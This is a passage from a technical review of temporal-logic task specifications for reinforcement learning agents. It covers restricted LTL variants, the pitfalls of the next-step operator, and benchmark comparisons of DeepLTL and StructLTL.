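The agent must eventually carry a crate permanently. If it ever picks up a vase, it must later stand at the door without a crate. An agent that never picks up a vase never has to go to the door, so a high score on this task is no evidence that it has learned to go there after picking one up.

A set of responses can also force a patrol once something triggers the first. Another of their formulas requires a visit to red, every visit to red to be followed by green and then yellow, and every visit to yellow to be followed by a return to red. Since the zones don't overlap, no finite trace satisfies it, as with the alternation between office and charger in the section on finite traces.

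### What the smaller languages give up

Many experiments use a restricted language from the start, such as co-safe LTL. Whenever a trace satisfies a co-safe formula, some finite prefix is enough to confirm it, so the language can't express avoiding something for ever, patrolling indefinitely, or reaching a condition and staying there. A designer can still impose a safety rule while the agent works, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did by requiring their agent to be in a shelter at night, but the rule stops applying once the task is complete.

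Bounded LTL puts a step limit on every temporal operator. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, give the example

$$F_{[0,H]}\,\text{goal} \land G_{[0,H]}\,\neg\text{obstacle},$$

which requires a robot to reach its goal within $H$ steps and hit nothing during the whole period, including after it arrives. The language cannot express anything about what happens after the last limit. In return, the first labels of a run always settle the formula. Such formulas are finitary, the one kind for which Yang and colleagues proved that learning with a guarantee is possible in every environment.

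Li and colleagues objected to compulsory time limits. A robot that puts a beer in the fridge has to open the door, place the beer and close the door, but none of these actions has to finish by a particular step. If the designer guesses a limit that the hardware can't meet, the robot will find no policy that satisfies the formula, even though it could have done the task without the limit.

Their truncated LTL therefore does not require time limits and works on finite runs of any length. It replaces atomic propositions with comparisons such as "the distance to the goal is below 0.2", so every formula gets a robustness score, which the agent receives as a reward at the end of the run. It also adds an operator T, "then", where φ T ψ means that ψ is true at some step and φ is true at some earlier step.

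What truncated LTL gives up is goals without an end, and its formulas can hide the loss. In the first experiment, a simulated arm with three joints had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles:

$$F G(d_{\text{goal}} < 0.2) \land G(d_1 > r_1 \land d_2 > r_2).$$

The score for the first part is

$$\max_{t}\ \min_{t' \ge t}\ (0.2 - d_{\text{goal}}(t')).$$

Every minimum includes the last step, and the minimum that starts at the last step includes only that step, so the whole expression equals 0.2 minus the distance at the last step. The formula therefore rewards an arm for ending at the goal, regardless of whether it stayed there. An arm at distances 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 scores −0.3, while one at 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.1.

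On this task, the logical reward did about as well as a carefully tuned distance-based reward. On a second task, visiting three goals in order, it did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from a reward for discrete events. Li and colleagues compared all the policies by robustness score, which is what the logical reward maximises, so the comparison favours their method. The score is still a reasonable measure, because a positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula.

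This kind of reward fails on patrols. Shah and colleagues tried it on two tasks, visiting four coloured zones for ever and pressing two buttons for ever while avoiding moving obstacles, and the agents never completed a round. Shah and colleagues' own method averaged 1.8 rounds per run on the first task and 2.6 on the second. The truncated reading may explain the failure. Under that reading, G F p depends only on the last step of a finite run, so the score for the four-zone patrol is the agent's final closeness to whichever zone it is furthest from satisfying. The agent maximises that score by finishing somewhere between the zones.

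Work on many tasks at once often samples its formulas from a small grammar. Jackermeier and Abate drew their random tests from two templates. One is a plain sequence, such as F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)). The other adds something to avoid at each stage:

$$\neg p_1\ U\ (p_2 \land (\neg p_3\ U\ p_4)).$$

Such a grammar can generate unlimited tasks of controlled difficulty, but none that involve choices or responses, or that need an infinite trace. Good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of performance on LTL as a whole, which is why both recent papers add hand-written formulas.

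### Why X is rare

All the recent papers include X in their definitions of LTL, but none of the 62 formulas counted in the last two rows of the first table contains it. Geometric LTL omits X from its grammar.

One reason is that the meaning of X depends on the length of a time step, which is often an arbitrary choice in the simulator. If a program samples a robot's position twice as often, the trace {b}, {}, {o} becomes {b}, {b}, {}, {}, {o}, {o}. This can change the truth value of a formula with X, but not of one without it, because U and the operators defined from it depend only on the order in which labels change. For example, F(b ∧ X F b), which requires the robot to be at its charger at two different steps, is false on the first trace and true on the second, although the robot visited the charger only once in both.

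Li and colleagues did use X, and their formulas show the difficulty of using it. To stop the simulated arm from returning to a goal, they required G(g → X G ¬g) for each goal g. Read literally, this formula requires the arm's hand to be away from the goal one step after it comes near, so even a short pause there violates it. The formula G(g → (g W G ¬g)) forbids a second visit but lets the first last any number of steps.

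In their experiment with a real robot, the robot had to drop a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula included

$$(\text{closed}\ U\ \text{slot}) \land G(\text{slot} \to X G\,\text{open}).$$

The gripper has to be closed at the last step before it reaches the slot and open at the first step after, which gives it two steps to open. The robot received 20 commands per second, so those two steps lasted a tenth of a second. At 10 commands per second, the same formula would have allowed twice as long.

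X is safer when each step is one deliberate action. In the Sapientino task from the restraining bolt experiments, the formula uses X so that the beep the robot has just made isn't also counted as the next one.

Many tasks don't need X even for strict order, because F(c ∧ F o) is enough when the two places never overlap. U can also describe a change. A designer might write crate ∧ X ¬crate for putting a crate down. Jackermeier and colleagues instead write

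$$\text{crate} \land B \land (B\ U\ (\neg\text{crate} \land B)),$$

which requires the agent to be in region B with a crate and to stay in B until it no longer holds one. This works whatever the length of a step.

### DeepLTL: one policy for finite and endless tasks

Until recently, agents that could follow unseen formulas mostly handled only co-safe ones. DeepLTL extended the range by training the agent on random lists of stages, which are simpler than formulas. Each stage has labels to reach and labels to avoid. In each episode, the agent gets one list, with a reward of 1 for completing it and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid. The lists become harder as the agent improves.

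The program uses formulas only after training. It builds a Büchi automaton for the new formula and searches for paths from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. It turns each path into a list of stages. For the robot's patrol, one list would be "reach the charger, avoiding hazards; reach the office, avoiding hazards", repeated a few times. The program picks the list with the highest estimated return, according to the agent's value function. The agent follows that list until the automaton changes state, and then the program chooses again.

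Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 finite tasks in three environments: a 7×7 grid of letters, a plane where a simulated robot steers between coloured zones, and FlatWorld. One of the grid tasks is

$$((a \lor b \lor c \lor d) \to F(e \land F(f \land F g)))\ U\ (h \land F i).$$

If the agent visits a, b, c or d before reaching h, it must then visit e, f and g in order. It can avoid this requirement by staying off a, b, c and d until it reaches h. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL both always succeeded, but DeepLTL took 9.5 steps on average and GCRL-LTL took 25.6. LTL2Action, which takes the remaining formula directly as input, succeeded in 44% of runs.

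Across the 16 tasks, success rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for DeepLTL, from 0.07 to 1.00 for LTL2Action, and from 0 to 1.00 for GCRL-LTL. Each rate is an average over five training runs, with 500 test episodes per run.

A formula's length poorly predicted its difficulty. DeepLTL satisfied one formula with 12 temporal operators and 11 propositions in 98% of runs, although it needed an automaton with 656 states. It satisfied the much shorter ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g) in only 82%, because avoiding five letters leaves little free space on the grid. Once DeepLTL has reduced a formula to stages, the difficulty depends on how hard each stage is in the environment.

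DeepLTL can also follow automata that no LTL formula describes. In one test, the agent had to reach blue after an even number of visits to green, and yellow after an even number of visits to magenta. It succeeded in 96% of runs. Few other learning experiments need this kind of counting, which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced LDLf to express.

Tasks without an end have no success rate. For patrol tasks, Jackermeier and Abate instead counted the rounds completed per episode. For stabilising tasks, they counted how many steps the agent stayed in place after using the automaton's guess to commit to staying.

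| Task in the plane of coloured zones | Measure | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| G F blue ∧ G F green | rounds | 3.14 | 4.16 |
| patrol blue, green and yellow, never enter magenta | rounds | 1.31 | 1.71 |
| F G blue | steps | 266 | 563 |
| F G magenta ∧ G ¬yellow | steps | 407 | 588 |

The counts show that the agent makes progress and does so faster than the earlier method. They are weaker evidence that it satisfies the formula, because an agent that completes four rounds and then enters the forbidden zone gets the same count as one that completes four rounds safely before time runs out. The stabilising comparison is also somewhat unfair to GCRL-LTL, which cannot choose when to commit. The experimenters committed it the first time it entered the target zone, even if it was only passing through.

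### StructLTL: more conditions at once

DeepLTL represents each stage as a set of labels, and these sets grow quickly when many propositions can be true together. With four independent propositions, for example, the formula a ∧ ¬c covers four labels. StructLTL, the method of Jackermeier and colleagues, gives the network the formula itself instead of the set, so an agent that has learned about a and c separately can reuse that knowledge. The network also takes later stages into account when choosing how to complete the current one.

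They tested it in two environments. The first is a new version of the coloured zones in which all the green zones vanish when the agent first enters a purple one. The formula F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red doesn't specify an order, but the agent has to reach green before purple to satisfy it. The second is a warehouse where the agent carries crates and vases between regions, so several propositions are often true at once.

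The paper lists 18 finite tasks and 18 infinite ones, with each set split almost evenly between the two environments. The table gives success rates on four of the finite tasks. GenZ-LTL is a recent method that pursues one stage at a time. In the first environment it can use a hand-designed simplification of its observations, but it does not use it here.

| Task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
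|---|---|---|---|---|
| visit all four colours | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| visit region A, the door and region B in order, carrying nothing before A | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| put a crate down in B, never dropping one on the way | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| put a crate down in A and a vase down at the door | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Over ten training runs with 512 test episodes each, StructLTL's success rates on the 18 tasks ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, and DeepLTL's from 0.52 to 0.99. The gap was largest when the agents had trained on combinations of at most two conditions and were then tested on combinations of three. On a task that required carrying a crate and a vase into region A and putting both down there, StructLTL succeeded 96% of the time and DeepLTL 4%.

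Eleven of the 18 infinite tasks require the agent to stay in a place or keep holding an object. The others are patrols, including one where the agent must pick up and put down both vases and crates forever without entering region A. StructLTL averaged the most visits to accepting states on 16 of the 18 tasks, with 881 visits in 1,000 steps on F G A. The exceptions were one warehouse task, where DeepLTL did better, and a three-colour patrol, where GenZ-LTL, with its simplified observations, completed more rounds.
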